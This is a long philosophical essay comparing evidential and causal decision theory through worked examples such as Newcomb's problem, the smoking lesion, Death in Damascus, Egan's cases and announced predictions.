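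Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. CDT earns each player an extra $1,000 from the transparent box but costs her an average of Δ × $1,000,000 from the opaque one, so it does better only if Δ is less than 0.001. If the probability of a two-boxing forecast would be 0.9 under CDT and 0.1 under EDT, average winnings are $101,000 under CDT and $900,000 under EDT. If the predictor uses only age and sex, which don't depend on the theory a player follows, the probability might be 0.5 under either theory. Average winnings are then $501,000 under CDT and $500,000 under EDT.

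So a tiny influence on the forecast is enough to make EDT the better theory to teach. For this comparison, Sjölander assumes that people's beliefs about the relevant averages are correct, and that theories which recommend the same act for everyone lead to the same forecasts. He also considers theories that tell people to choose at random. If the forecast responds weakly to small increases in the probability of two-boxing but strongly to larger ones, the best policy may be to two-box with some probability between 0 and 1. The probability of the act matters a great deal here because the policy-maker sets it and the predictor reacts to it.

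A two-boxer can accept all these results. She can agree that parents who expect their children to meet the predictor should raise them to be one-boxers, and still think that a child already facing the boxes should take both. But if the parents plan to wait until the boxes are filled and then advise the child to take both, and the predictor can foresee that the child will follow this advice, he will leave the opaque box empty.

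## The smoking lesion: when an inclination already carries the news

EDT and CDT can conflict even when nobody makes a prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a craving to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers only because more of them have the lesion. A woman who knows all this and would enjoy smoking wonders whether to smoke.

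*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* recounts the story's disreputable history. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition caused both cancer and the desire to smoke, and they assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. Under CDT, such people should smoke if they enjoy it, since on that hypothesis smoking does them no harm. Under EDT, it seems they should stop, because smoking is a sign of cancer. Lewis, quoted in *Egan and Agents*, called this an ostrich's policy of "managing the news". In the story, a smoker who quit to avoid the bad sign would give up a pleasure without improving her health.

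Medical cases like this one are awkward for EDT because people feel surer about them than about Newcomb's problem. *Egan and Agents* uses Huw Price's example of a chocolate lover who learns that chocolate doesn't cause his migraines. Instead, the bodily state that leads to a migraine also makes people eat chocolate. Almost anyone would tell him to keep eating it. Defenders of EDT can agree, because they deny that EDT forbids the chocolate or the cigarettes.

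### A population of 1,000

Suppose that 500 people in a population of 1,000 have the craving, and 300 of them have the lesion. Of the 500 without the craving, 50 have the lesion. Eighty per cent of the people with the craving smoke, as do 20 per cent of those without it. The craving is the only link between the lesion and smoking, so within each group, people with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than people without it.

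| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 400 | 240 | 100 | 60 |
| No craving | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Everyone | 500 | 250 | 500 | 100 |

Half of the smokers have the lesion, compared with a fifth of the non-smokers. Suppose smoking is worth 1 to the woman and cancer −10, and people get cancer if and only if they have the lesion. If she knows only these population figures, then under EDT smoking is worth 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4 and abstaining is worth −0.2 × 10 = −2, so she should abstain. CDT uses her overall credence that she has the lesion, 0.35, for both options. Smoking is then worth 1 − 0.35 × 10 = −2.5 and abstaining −3.5, so she should smoke.

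But she can also check whether she has the craving. If she has it, only the first row of the table applies to her. In that row, 240 of the 400 smokers and 60 of the 100 non-smokers have the lesion, 60 per cent in each case. EDT now values smoking at 1 − 6 = −5 and abstaining at −6, so it recommends smoking. If she has no craving, the chance of a lesion is 10 per cent whether she smokes or not, so she should smoke if she would still enjoy it.

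### The tickle defence

This is the *tickle defence* of EDT, which takes its name from the idea that the lesion produces a noticeable "tickle". It has four steps:

1. The lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving.
2. A person who is deciding whether to smoke can tell whether she has the craving.
3. Once she knows that she has it, her credence that she has the lesion is the same whether she supposes that she smokes or that she abstains.
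4. Smoking would therefore bring no further bad news, and EDT recommends it for the pleasure.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the craving *screens off* the choice from the lesion. Anyone who knows about the craving learns nothing more about the lesion from the choice. The Alignment Forum's page *Smoking lesion* accordingly attributes the advice to abstain only to "naive" EDT.

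Non-smokers have a good health record because 400 of the 500 never had the craving. A woman who has the craving but abstains belongs with the other 100, most of whom have the lesion. The forum post *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at motives. Abstaining because you can't stand tobacco is good news about your health, but abstaining to avoid cancer gives you no new information about it.

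Noticing the craving also raises the woman's option-credence for smoking from 50 per cent, when she knew only the figures for everyone, to 80 per cent. As in Newcomb's problem, a change in option-credence alone does not affect EDT's advice. The advice changed here because the craving made both conditional credences 0.6. CDT favours smoking by 1 throughout.

So the confusion claim fails for the smoking lesion. The argument for abstaining uses P(S|A), and one can accept it without thinking that the woman is unable to smoke or unable to abstain. If the tickle defence is right, the argument's mistake is to use population-wide figures when she has better evidence about herself. She would make the mistake the confusion claim describes if she reasoned that she can't abstain because 80 per cent of people with her craving smoke.

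### Eells's version

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that even without a craving, a rational agent's beliefs and desires can give her the same evidence about a common cause. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person choose something only by giving her beliefs and desires that make it the best choice, and that she believes this about herself. Under these assumptions, if she knows what she believes and wants, she can't learn anything more about the cause from her choice.

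Suppose the lesion causes no pangs but makes people value smoking more highly. The woman can still notice that smoking is worth 1 to her, which gives her the same evidence as the craving did. Huttegger explains that such a fact about an agent's own beliefs and desires is a *metatickle*. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, similarly held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, by which time her choice gives her no new evidence.

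Lewis replied in 1981 that the argument works only for agents who know themselves well. Other people need advice too, and they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are until they act. The 1,000-person example supports his point. If the woman is only 90 per cent sure that she has the craving, smoking will make her more confident that she has it. Her credence that she has the lesion is about 0.59 if she smokes and 0.45 if she abstains. The expected value under EDT is then −4.9 for smoking and −4.5 for abstaining, so EDT recommends abstaining. If she is 95 per cent sure, the two credences are close enough that EDT recommends smoking.

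Huttegger answers that every theory of rational choice makes idealising assumptions. CDT, for example, requires people to weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses, which they may also be unable to do. He thinks we should compare the best version of each theory. That is reasonable if we want to know whether the two theories agree for an ideal agent, but it doesn't answer Lewis's complaint. Under CDT, the woman should smoke even if she has no idea whether she has the craving, whereas under EDT she should smoke only if she is nearly certain one way or the other.

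*Egan and Agents* offers a remedy that doesn't depend on introspection. The woman knows that her choice won't change whether she has the lesion. Supposing that she abstains lowers her credence that she has it, which misleads her if she has the lesion, and supposing that she smokes raises that credence, which misleads her if she lacks it. The paper therefore proposes that she replace these conditional credences with "fictive" ones that are the same for both choices. This gives the right advice about smoking, but the paper concedes that it borrows an element of CDT. A strict follower of EDT will ask why the woman should decide by credences she doesn't have.

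Lewis's other objection is that something besides beliefs and desires may influence a choice. Suppose that 90 per cent of people with both the craving and the lesion smoke, compared with 65 per cent of those with the craving alone. As before, 400 of the 500 people with the craving smoke, but now 270 of them (67.5 per cent) have the lesion, compared with only 30 of the 100 who abstain. A woman who is certain she has the craving therefore still gets bad news if she smokes. Under EDT, smoking has a value of −5.75 and abstaining has a value of −3.

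The usual story doesn't settle whether the lesion works in this way. A contributor to the forum discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* notes that there is no agreed version of the problem, and argues that if the lesion affects a person's ability to reason, what she should do is ill defined, because she may be unable to carry out some strategies or may succeed only with some probability. These are different situations. A lesion that overrode every decision to abstain would take that option away, as Frankfurt's demon does, but a lesion that makes 90 per cent of people smoke leaves abstaining open to anyone who would abstain if she wanted to enough. The confusion claim is right about this argument if the argument treats the second lesion like the first.

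Another forum post, *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, also suggests that the problem may be underspecified. It then describes a variant in which a gene makes people smoke and also makes smoking dangerous for them. This variant counts against CDT in much the same way as the murder lesion in the next section.

### Whether the defence carries over to Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, whatever the predictor detected in the player plays the role of the lesion. Huttegger imagines that the player feels a literal tickle in her finger if and only if the million is in the opaque box. Once she has checked for the tickle, she knows what is in the box and should take both boxes even under EDT. Eells thought that a rational player could reach the same decision without a tickle. If the predictor's forecast and her choice both come from her beliefs and desires, and she knows what these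 are, then her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. If her credence that the million is there is 0.7 whichever option she takes, EDT values one-boxing at $700,000 and two-boxing at $701,000.

*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* denies that this kind of reasoning could ever justify two-boxing. Eells's argument does justify it if his assumptions hold, but some descriptions of the problem rule them out. Neal's description does, because his condition on what the player knows also covers her inclinations.

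The assumptions also fail if she believes the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can learn by reflection. Huttegger accepts that her choice would then still be evidence about the box, and that she might one-box under EDT. He says such a player does not see herself as acting with *integrity*, by which he means choosing purely on the basis of her credences, her values and a decision rule she endorses. He finds her position uncomfortable but not irrational. It may also be common, since people often misjudge why they do things.

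The philosopher Paul Horwich further objected that even a player who knows her beliefs and desires may not know how they produce her choice, and may doubt that she follows EDT at all. Eells responded with a version in which the player works out the values of her options, notices which way she is leaning, and recalculates until nothing changes. Brian Skyrms showed that this process need not end in two-boxing.

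In Skyrms's model, the player becomes more confident that she will take whichever option currently has the higher EDT value. As she grows more certain, her choice becomes less informative, so the gap shrinks between her credence that the million is there if she one-boxes and her credence that it is there if she two-boxes. One-boxing has the higher value as long as this gap is above 0.001, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. An undecided player leans further towards one-boxing until the gap reaches 0.001. The options then have equal EDT value, and she stops, almost sure that she will one-box but with what Skyrms calls "nagging Eellsian doubts".

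Let x be her option-credence in two-boxing, and suppose for illustration that the gap is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), which is 0.8 when x is 0.5. Then x settles at about 0.0003, unless it started above about 0.9997, in which case she ends up certain of two-boxing. In this model her initial option-credence does affect where EDT leads her, because it affects how much news her choice contains, though she can take either option throughout.

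Eells replied that a player who needs to decide soon will avoid getting stuck. Huttegger objects that her sense of urgency is not part of EDT, so Eells has in effect proposed a new theory. Huttegger instead lets the gap keep shrinking while she reflects, even when the two options look equally good. He sees no reason for her to stop thinking at that point, since her choice is still informative. Once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher value. She may lean towards one box at first, but she then becomes certain that she will take both.

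Huttegger has shown that a follower of EDT can arrive at two-boxing in a sensible way. But he assumes in his model that reflection shrinks the gap. If the predictor's accuracy stays at 90 per cent for each choice however long she reflects, the gap stays at 0.8 and EDT still recommends one-boxing.

### The popcorn problem

In both the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem, one option is better in every state, so EDT has to recommend it once the choice gives no information about the state. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) describes a case in which neither option is better in every state. A film-goer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She believes that the word "POPCORN" flashes on the screen, too fast for her to notice, when and only when there is popcorn. She is suggestible, and she is nearly sure that she will go to the lobby if and only if the message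 influences her.

Suppose that finding popcorn is worth 10, a wasted trip −5, missing popcorn that was there −1, and staying put when there is none 0. Her credence that there is popcorn is 0.95 if she goes and 0.01 if she stays, and she is 1 per cent likely to go, so her overall credence is about 0.02. Under EDT, going has a value of 9.25 and staying −0.01. If she follows EDT, she comes to expect that she will go, and so becomes confident that there is popcorn. Sobel grants Eells that her choice may eventually stop being evidence about the popcorn. But by then she is convinced that there is popcorn whether she goes or not, and EDT still recommends going. He thinks she should clearly stay in her seat, as CDT recommended at the start.

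A defender of EDT could reply that the moviegoer's inclination to go is no sign of popcorn, because a calculation persuaded her, not a message on the screen. But she was nearly sure that only the message would get her out of her seat, so she may take the calculation itself as a sign that the message has influenced her.

Her option-credence also affects what CDT recommends. If the conditional credences stay at 0.95 and 0.01, CDT recommends staying when her credence that she will go is below about 32 per cent, and going when it is higher.

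## Death in Damascus: when expecting a choice makes it worse

In Sobel's popcorn problem, going to the lobby looks better the more confidently the film-goer expects to go. In a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, an option looks worse the more confidently the agent expects to choose it. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo that night, but Death finds him there the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment had always been in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces versions of the story back to at least the ninth century.

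Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by supposing that Death works from an appointment book. He fills it in weeks ahead, using very reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if he is in the city the book names. The man knows all this and has to decide whether to ride to Aleppo or stay in Damascus.

Suppose surviving is worth 10 to him, dying is worth 0 and the trip costs 1. Death predicts correctly for 90 per cent of the people who go to Aleppo and 90 per cent of those who stay. Let p be the man's option-credence in going to Aleppo. His credence that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. CDT uses this figure for both options, because he cannot influence what is in the book:

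Aleppo: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) − 1 = 8 − 8p

Damascus: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p.

| p | Credence that the book names Aleppo | CDT: Aleppo | CDT: Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 7/16 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 8.2 |

If he is nearly sure which option he will choose, CDT recommends the other one. Going and staying have equal value under CDT when p is 7/16. Without the 1 subtracted for the trip, they would be equal at 1/2. Under EDT, Aleppo is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 and Damascus is worth 1, whatever p is, so he should stay in Damascus.

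In Newcomb's problem, p did not affect CDT's advice, because two-boxing is better whatever the box contains. Here the better city depends on which one is written in the book, so raising p lowers the value of one city and raises the value of the other.

The man might despair and conclude that he can't survive. This would be the mistake that the confusion claim describes, because the book names only one city and he can spend tomorrow in the other. He doesn't know which city that is, and whatever he decides will be evidence that he has picked the wrong one. Correcting his mistake doesn't make CDT's advice stable, though, because the calculation already assumed that he could go or stay.

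### Choosing only what still looks best

Richard Jeffrey proposed that people should choose only *ratifiable* options. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best when you suppose that you have decided on it. Joyce defines a causal version, which compares the options' expected effects using the credences you would have after deciding irrevocably. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing passes this test, because a player expects to gain $1,000 by taking both boxes whether she is certain she will take both or certain she will take one.

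Neither city is ratifiable. Once the man has decided on Aleppo, p is 1, and Aleppo is worth 0 compared with 9 for Damascus. Once he has decided to stay in Damascus, p is 0, and Damascus is worth 1 compared with 8 for Aleppo. If rationality required a ratifiable option, he would be irrational whichever city he chose.

Joyce considers a weaker requirement, which forbids choosing an option you know you will regret only if you have another you would not regret. The man would regret either choice, so by this standard his problem comes from his situation and not from any irrationality on his part. But the requirement doesn't help him choose.

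### Deliberating until the credences settle

Eells's critics applied Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation to EDT and Newcomb's problem, and it can also be used with CDT. The man averages the two cities' values, weighting each by how likely he is to choose that city, and then leans further towards whichever city's value is above the average.

Joyce gives a simple rule of this kind, which multiplies the probability of each option by its value divided by the average value. If p starts at 0.1, Aleppo is worth 7.2 and the average is 0.1 × 7.2 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.34, so p becomes 0.1 × 7.2 / 2.34, or about 0.31. Two more rounds take p to 0.42 and then 0.43, and it continues to approach 7/16, where the cities have equal value and he has no reason to lean further towards either. Armendt notes that a man who revised his credences in large jumps might swing back and forth for a while, but would settle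 without swinging if he revised them continuously.

Philosophers disagree about why the settled state matters. Frank Arntzenius argued in 2008 that an ideally rational person would never have the wrong credences, and so must be in the settled state from the start. On his view, the story about gradual revision only helps us see that such a state exists.

Joyce distinguishes valuing options from acting on those values. The man should always value the cities by his current credences, but he should act on those values only if two conditions hold. He must have taken account of all the available evidence about what his options would cause, which here includes evidence about his own leanings. The values must also be consistent with his being confident that he will do what is best according to them. With p at 0.1, he meets neither condition. The case for Aleppo depends on his being unlikely to go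 there, and once he notices that he prefers Aleppo, he should think he is more likely to go. He meets both conditions only when p is 7/16.

Joyce objects that the man cannot rely on a calculation that assumes he will ignore its result. This is consistent with Joyce's own rule against arguing from "I am unlikely to do A" to "I should not do A", because Joyce does not treat the low probability of going to Aleppo as a reason against going.

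Armendt thinks CDT needs no such additions. In his view, the theory correctly evaluates the options using whatever credences the man has at each moment, and if the man has to choose before they settle, he should act on the ones he has. Thinking takes time, and an argument that everyone must finish deliberating applies only where deliberation has no downside. This seems right as an account of how people with deadlines should use the theory. Mullen's *Options for Decision Theory* (2018) also uses the credences an agent has before choosing, even if her choice would then change them. The drawback of both views is that whether the man should go or stay can depend on when he has to choose.

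### A credence is not a decision

One objection is that a man who settles on a credence of 7/16 in going to Aleppo hasn't decided to do anything. Arntzenius answers that acting in this state of mind means performing a *mixed act*, which results in going to Aleppo with probability 7/16 and staying with probability 9/16. Schwarz describes the state as indecision, which causes an act just as a decision does, though which act it causes is a matter of chance from the agent's point of view.

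Schwarz objects that this becomes implausible if someone can predict the result. If Death is right about 90 per cent of undecided people too, their indecision does not protect them as a fair lottery would. Oddly, in the settled state, the man thinks he would have a 55 per cent chance of surviving if he went and a 45 per cent chance if he stayed, but he is only 10 per cent confident that he will survive.

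Joyce instead says that since the cities are tied, the man can simply pick one, as a shopper picks one of two identical tins without thinking it better. On this view, the 7/16 measures how strongly he is motivated to go to Aleppo, all things considered, and it is below one half because the ride is a nuisance. He can infer from it that people with his motives go to Aleppo 7 times in 16, but not necessarily that this is the probability that he will. He will regret whichever city he picks, but Joyce thinks this is unobjectionable when every option would bring regret. Armendt similarly advises anyone who can see that deliberation will end in a tie to skip the calculation and pick.

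Picking explains how the man gets out of the house, but it is hard to combine with the reasoning that produced the tie. Death predicted where the man would go, so his leanings matter to the calculation only as evidence of where he will go. If the 7/16 is no longer a prediction when he finishes deliberating, he needs some other reason to think that the book names Aleppo with probability 0.45.

### Tossing a coin

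Harper argued in 1986 that the man could do better by randomising. In the version where the trip costs nothing, neither city is ratifiable but an even chance of each is. Joyce replies that randomising does not generally help. His argument, made about a problem of Egan's, carries over to Damascus. If deciding to use a coin tells the man nothing about what is in the book, his credences about the book stay the same. If p was 0.2, Aleppo is worth 6.4, Damascus 2.6 and a fair coin 4.5, halfway between them. Aleppo still looks better than the coin, so the coin is not ratifiable either. The coin would be as good as the better city only if the two were already tied, and then he wouldn't need it. Randomising could also fail because he might ignore the coin once it had landed, or because Death might punish people who use one.

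The blog post *Dicing with death* discusses a version Arif Ahmed published in 2014 that makes the problem worse for CDT. For a small fee, the man can let a coin toss decide, and Death can't predict how the coin will land. Tossing it reduces his chance of dying from nearly 1 to 1/2, but CDT seems to advise against it.

With the figures used here, CDT never recommends the toss. Before the fee, tossing a fair coin is worth 4.5 whatever the man believes about the book, because it gives him an even chance of surviving and an even chance of having to travel. A fee of 0.1 lowers this to 4.4. The CDT values of the two cities always add up to 9, so at least one city is worth 4.5 or more. EDT recommends the toss, because under EDT it is worth 4.4, while Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo 0. Half of the people who pay the fee survive, compared with one in ten of those who don't.

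Causalists can correctly point out that everyone who refused the toss and died could have lived, without paying, by going to the other city. But no one knew which city that was, and a person who reasons this way expects to be wrong nine times out of ten. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can name the option that would have made any given player richer, whereas a causalist in this case can't name the city that would have saved someone until she has seen the book. The objection to CDT is therefore stronger here than the complaint that one-boxers end up richer.

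*Cheating Death in Damascus* presents problems of this type as decisive objections to both EDT and CDT. It instead proposes *functional decision theory*, which Neal describes as choosing what your decision procedure should output everywhere it is used. A predictor's model of you might be one of those places.

### A lesion and a button

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT recommends plainly irrational acts in cases with the same structure. In one, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Killing him would be very good for her, and missing would be very bad. She is a good shot, but she knows of a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and a shaking hand, so most people who shoot at someone miss.

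Joyce gives figures for a version of the case. Thirty per cent of people have the lesion, and 70 per cent of them would shoot and miss. Of the people without it, 10 per cent would shoot and hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and refraining 0. If Mary knows only this, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 under CDT, so she should shoot. But three quarters of those who shoot have the lesion, so if she became certain that she would shoot, the value of shooting would fall to −5. If she became certain that she wouldn't, her credence that she has the lesion would drop to 0.125 and the value would rise to 7.5. Under EDT, shooting is worth −5, so she should refrain.

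In Egan's other well-known case, which *Egan and Agents* discusses at length, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live with psychopaths than die. At first Paul thinks he is probably not a psychopath, so CDT recommends pressing. Egan finds this absurd, and the paper reports that philosophers with no training in decision theory mostly agreed with him in informal polls.

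Egan's general principle is that you should not choose an option that you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. Armendt answers that CDT never recommends that Mary do this. It recommends shooting only while she thinks she would probably hit. Once she notices that she is about to shoot, she expects to miss, and CDT then recommends refraining. Egan applies the advice for her earlier beliefs to her later ones. He also stops her deliberation at a point that suits his argument. If Mary went on to expect that she would refrain, she would have reason to think her hand was steady, and shooting would look good again.

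This answers Egan's argument from the general principle, but the settled state still seems too permissive. Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, his own death −90 and leaving the button alone 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 if he presses and 0.02 if he doesn't. Pressing and refraining are tied when his overall credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1, which happens when he is about 8.6 per cent likely to press. Joyce's account then allows him to pick either. Arntzenius holds that he should perform a mixed act that includes an 8.6 per cent chance of pressing. But pressing is worth −85 under EDT, and it is hard to believe that a sane person would consider it as good as refraining.

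Causalists can try to explain this reaction away. Armendt mentions Joyce's suggestion that people give too much weight to the possible loss, but he prefers to say that they have stopped deliberating after one step. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends causalists by appealing to risk aversion, though he regards the right response to pure decision instability as an open problem. Aversion to loss might explain the reaction to Paul, whose death would be much worse than anything he could gain. It explains less about the reaction to Mary, who would gain as much from a hit as she would lose from a miss.

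How Mary revises her credences affects even whether she ends up leaning towards shooting or refraining. Joyce describes two ways of revising them, both of which end with a credence of 0.5 that she has the lesion. If she keeps her conditional credences about the lesion fixed, at 0.75 if she shoots and 0.125 if she refrains, she ends up 60 per cent likely to shoot. He calls this *free* updating, because she treats her growing inclination as something the lesion does not constrain. With *constrained* updating, she instead keeps fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot. She thinks that only 10 per cent of people without the lesion shoot, and that she is no exception, however strongly she is drawn to shooting. She then ends up 40 per cent likely to shoot.

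Joyce prefers constrained updating but admits that he has no principled argument against free updating. So varying P(A) while holding every P(S|A) fixed, as the second test question requires, is a contestable model of how a person learns from her own leanings. In both models, CDT's initial advice to shoot depends on her being unlikely to shoot.

### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed has also combined the instability of Damascus with Newcomb's boxes. In his *Newcomb insurance* problem, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if he forecast two-boxing. After the player has chosen, but before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Neal sets out the total payoffs of her four possible plans:

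| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the forecast was, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one and betting "right". Taking one box and betting "wrong" likewise pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right". A follower of CDT who chooses a whole plan will therefore bet "wrong" and only has to decide how many boxes to take.

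Suppose the predictor is 80 per cent accurate, and let q be her option-credence in one-boxing. Taking one box and betting "wrong" is worth $75 whatever q is. Taking both boxes with the same bet is worth 200 × (0.2 + 0.6q) − 25 = 15 + 120q dollars, which is $27 if she is 10 per cent confident that she will one-box and $123 if she is 90 per cent confident. In both cases, the number of boxes she expects to take is the worse choice.

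Once she has taken one box or both, she should be 80 per cent confident that the forecast was right. Betting "right" then has an expected gain of 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5, so CDT recommends it, although she had ruled out every plan that included it. Ahmed uses this result against the two-boxer's complaint that a one-boxer could have done better whatever the forecast was. Here the same is true of someone who follows CDT one step at a time, and of a follower of EDT, who takes one box and bets "right" for an expected $85. Ahmed accepts the point about EDT, because he wants to show only that the complaint does not favour CDT.

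Neal thinks an organisation could stage the standard Newcomb problem with ordinary statistics, but he argues that staging this one would require fantastic technology. He imagines a player who has ten hours and a button that switches her choice between one box and two. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, and she doesn't know exactly when the time will run out. If she chooses between plans by CDT, she will press the button whenever the other option looks better, and pressing it will soon make the option she left look better again. Her final choice depends on when the clock stops. A stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could change it, and no predictor who relies on categories of people could foresee that.

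Anyone who describes the problem can forbid her to toss a coin, but Neal replies that her reasoning has itself become a way of randomising, and that forbidding it would mean forbidding CDT. Only a predictor who simulated her thoughts in detail could succeed. She might then be the simulation herself, and Neal calculates that CDT would agree with EDT that she should take one box and bet "right", for an expected payoff close to $125.

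This argument is good for a player who presses the button until the end, but weaker for one who takes Armendt's advice and picks. People may break ties in regular ways, such as always taking the simpler course, and a statistician could learn how often each category of people does so. If the predictor were accurate enough about them, the problem could arise without any simulation.

Neal leaves open whether his argument extends to other unstable problems, such as the "adversarial offer" that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described in 2021. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box he predicted she would not buy. At least one box therefore contains $3, so she must value one of them at $1.50 or more, and CDT recommends buying it. If the seller predicts correctly for 90 per cent of the people who buy each box, buyers get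 back an average of 30 cents for every dollar they spend.

### Damascus without option-credences

All the accounts of deliberation in this debate give the man an option-credence, here his credence p that he will go to Aleppo. A defender of the crowding-out thesis denies that he has one, and so has to explain what CDT can then recommend. CDT recommends Aleppo if his credence k that the book names Aleppo is below 0.45, and Damascus if k is above 0.45. With conditional credences of 0.9 and 0.1, k fixes p, since p = (k − 0.1) / 0.8. So if he has no p, he has no k either, and CDT recommends nothing.

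The defender could follow Levi's treatment of Newcomb's problem and deny that this is a proper decision problem. That is difficult to accept, because the man has two options and must take one of them by morning. Liu and Price would also allow the man to use either a credence he stored before deliberating or his tentative inclinations. If his stored credence that he would go to Aleppo was 20 per cent, CDT would recommend going, but this credence goes out of date as soon as he takes the advice seriously. If he uses an inclination instead, and it gives him a definite credence about the book, the equation implies that he has an option-credence too, even if he calls it something else.

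A better reply is to treat the gap as a range, as Rabinowicz's account of gaps suggests. Any p between 0 and 1 is consistent with the man's other credences, so Aleppo is worth between 0 and 8 and Damascus between 1 and 9. CDT can't rank two overlapping ranges, but a cautious rule that compares their lowest values favours Damascus. EDT also favours Damascus, and it needs only the conditional credences that Levi lets a deliberator keep. The crowding-out thesis therefore fits better with EDT than with CDT here, unless causalists add a rule for missing credences.

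Death in Damascus best supports the claim that expectation and choice interact, of the problems so far. The conditional credences stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and changing p alone reverses what CDT recommends. But the confusion claim does not explain the puzzle. The man's expectation affects how good each city looks but not whether he can go there, and EDT and CDT still disagree about the coin even when he distinguishes his expectation from his choice.

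## A prediction announced before the choice

In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, the agent knows that somebody has predicted her choice, but not what the prediction is. If she learned it before choosing, she could set out to prove it wrong. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell imagines a machine that predicts what people will do with 99 per cent accuracy, and a rebel named Bob. If someone puts the probability that Bob will do something at 50 per cent or more, he doesn't do it, and if they put it lower, he does. The machine is 99 per cent accurate about Bob too, as long as he hasn't seen its prediction.

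Suppose the researchers ask the machine how likely Bob is to press a button, and show him the answer. If the answer is 80 per cent, he leaves the button alone, and if it is 20 per cent, he presses it. No figure would be accurate, because Bob switches abruptly from pressing to not pressing at 50 per cent. A less defiant person might become steadily less likely to press as the announced figure rose, so that an announcement of 80 per cent made the chance of pressing 20 per cent. An announcement of 50 per cent would then be accurate.

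### Why the announcement fails

Suppose the machine can forecast only "press" or "don't press". Its forecast is correct only if Bob does what it predicts, but Bob always does the opposite, so neither forecast can be correct. A faster computer or a complete map of Bob's brain would not help, because Bob would still do the opposite of whatever the machine forecast.

Bob may still be completely predictable. Suppose the machine announces "press" whenever it can't find an answer that would come true. Anyone who knows this, and knows how Bob responds to announcements, can work out that he won't press. The machine could store that correct forecast in its memory, but if it showed the forecast to Bob, he would press the button.

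The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced this kind of case in 1965 and concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. The slip of paper shows that this conclusion is too strong. The puzzle also doesn't depend on anything special about human beings. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box that flashes a red light when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and a green light when the prediction is "red". A simple deterministic computer program could do the same.

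On one diagnosis, the forecast can fail because it is itself an event in the world it describes. In a deterministic universe, the initial conditions and the laws of nature fix both what the machine announces and what Bob does, but nothing guarantees that the two will match. An observer outside the universe could make her forecast match whatever Bob does, because forming it would not affect him. Determinism therefore implies that she could predict everything, but not that a machine inside the universe could announce a correct prediction to the person it concerns. Forecasters inside the universe succeed when their forecasts hardly affect the outcome, as when astronomers calculate the orbit of Jupiter.

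Ismael gives a similar explanation. To predict what the box will do, the machine needs the box's input, which is the machine's own prediction. Once it predicts that, it has to revise the prediction, and so on. She adds that no predictor inside the universe could know enough to foresee everything. However many past events it knew about, it would also need to know that no others could affect the outcome. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) objects to drawing lessons about determinism from such cases, arguing that they have no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. The slip of paper supports this objection, since Bob limits only what someone can truthfully announce to him.

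Askell concludes that "deliberation limits prediction". She claims only that some predictions about a deliberating agent must fail, which is weaker than the crowding-out thesis. Her claim is also broader, because it covers other people's predictions as well as the agent's own. She compares Bob with the halting problem in computer science. No program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because someone could write a program that checks the prediction about itself and does the opposite. She is less sure that Bob could always defy his own predictions. If he can't help knowing what he is about to do once he has formed an intention, he has no time left to defy the prediction.

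Joyce holds that it is always fallacious to argue "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" or "I am unlikely to do A, so I should do A". Askell points out that if Bob enjoys acting against expectations, including his own, he can sensibly take them into account. Suppose he gets a pleasure worth 5 from doing what he had thought unlikely, and doesn't otherwise care about the button. Then a low option-credence in pressing is a reason to press, which is an exception to the second part of Joyce's rule. The credence affects how much Bob would enjoy pressing, but not whether he can press.

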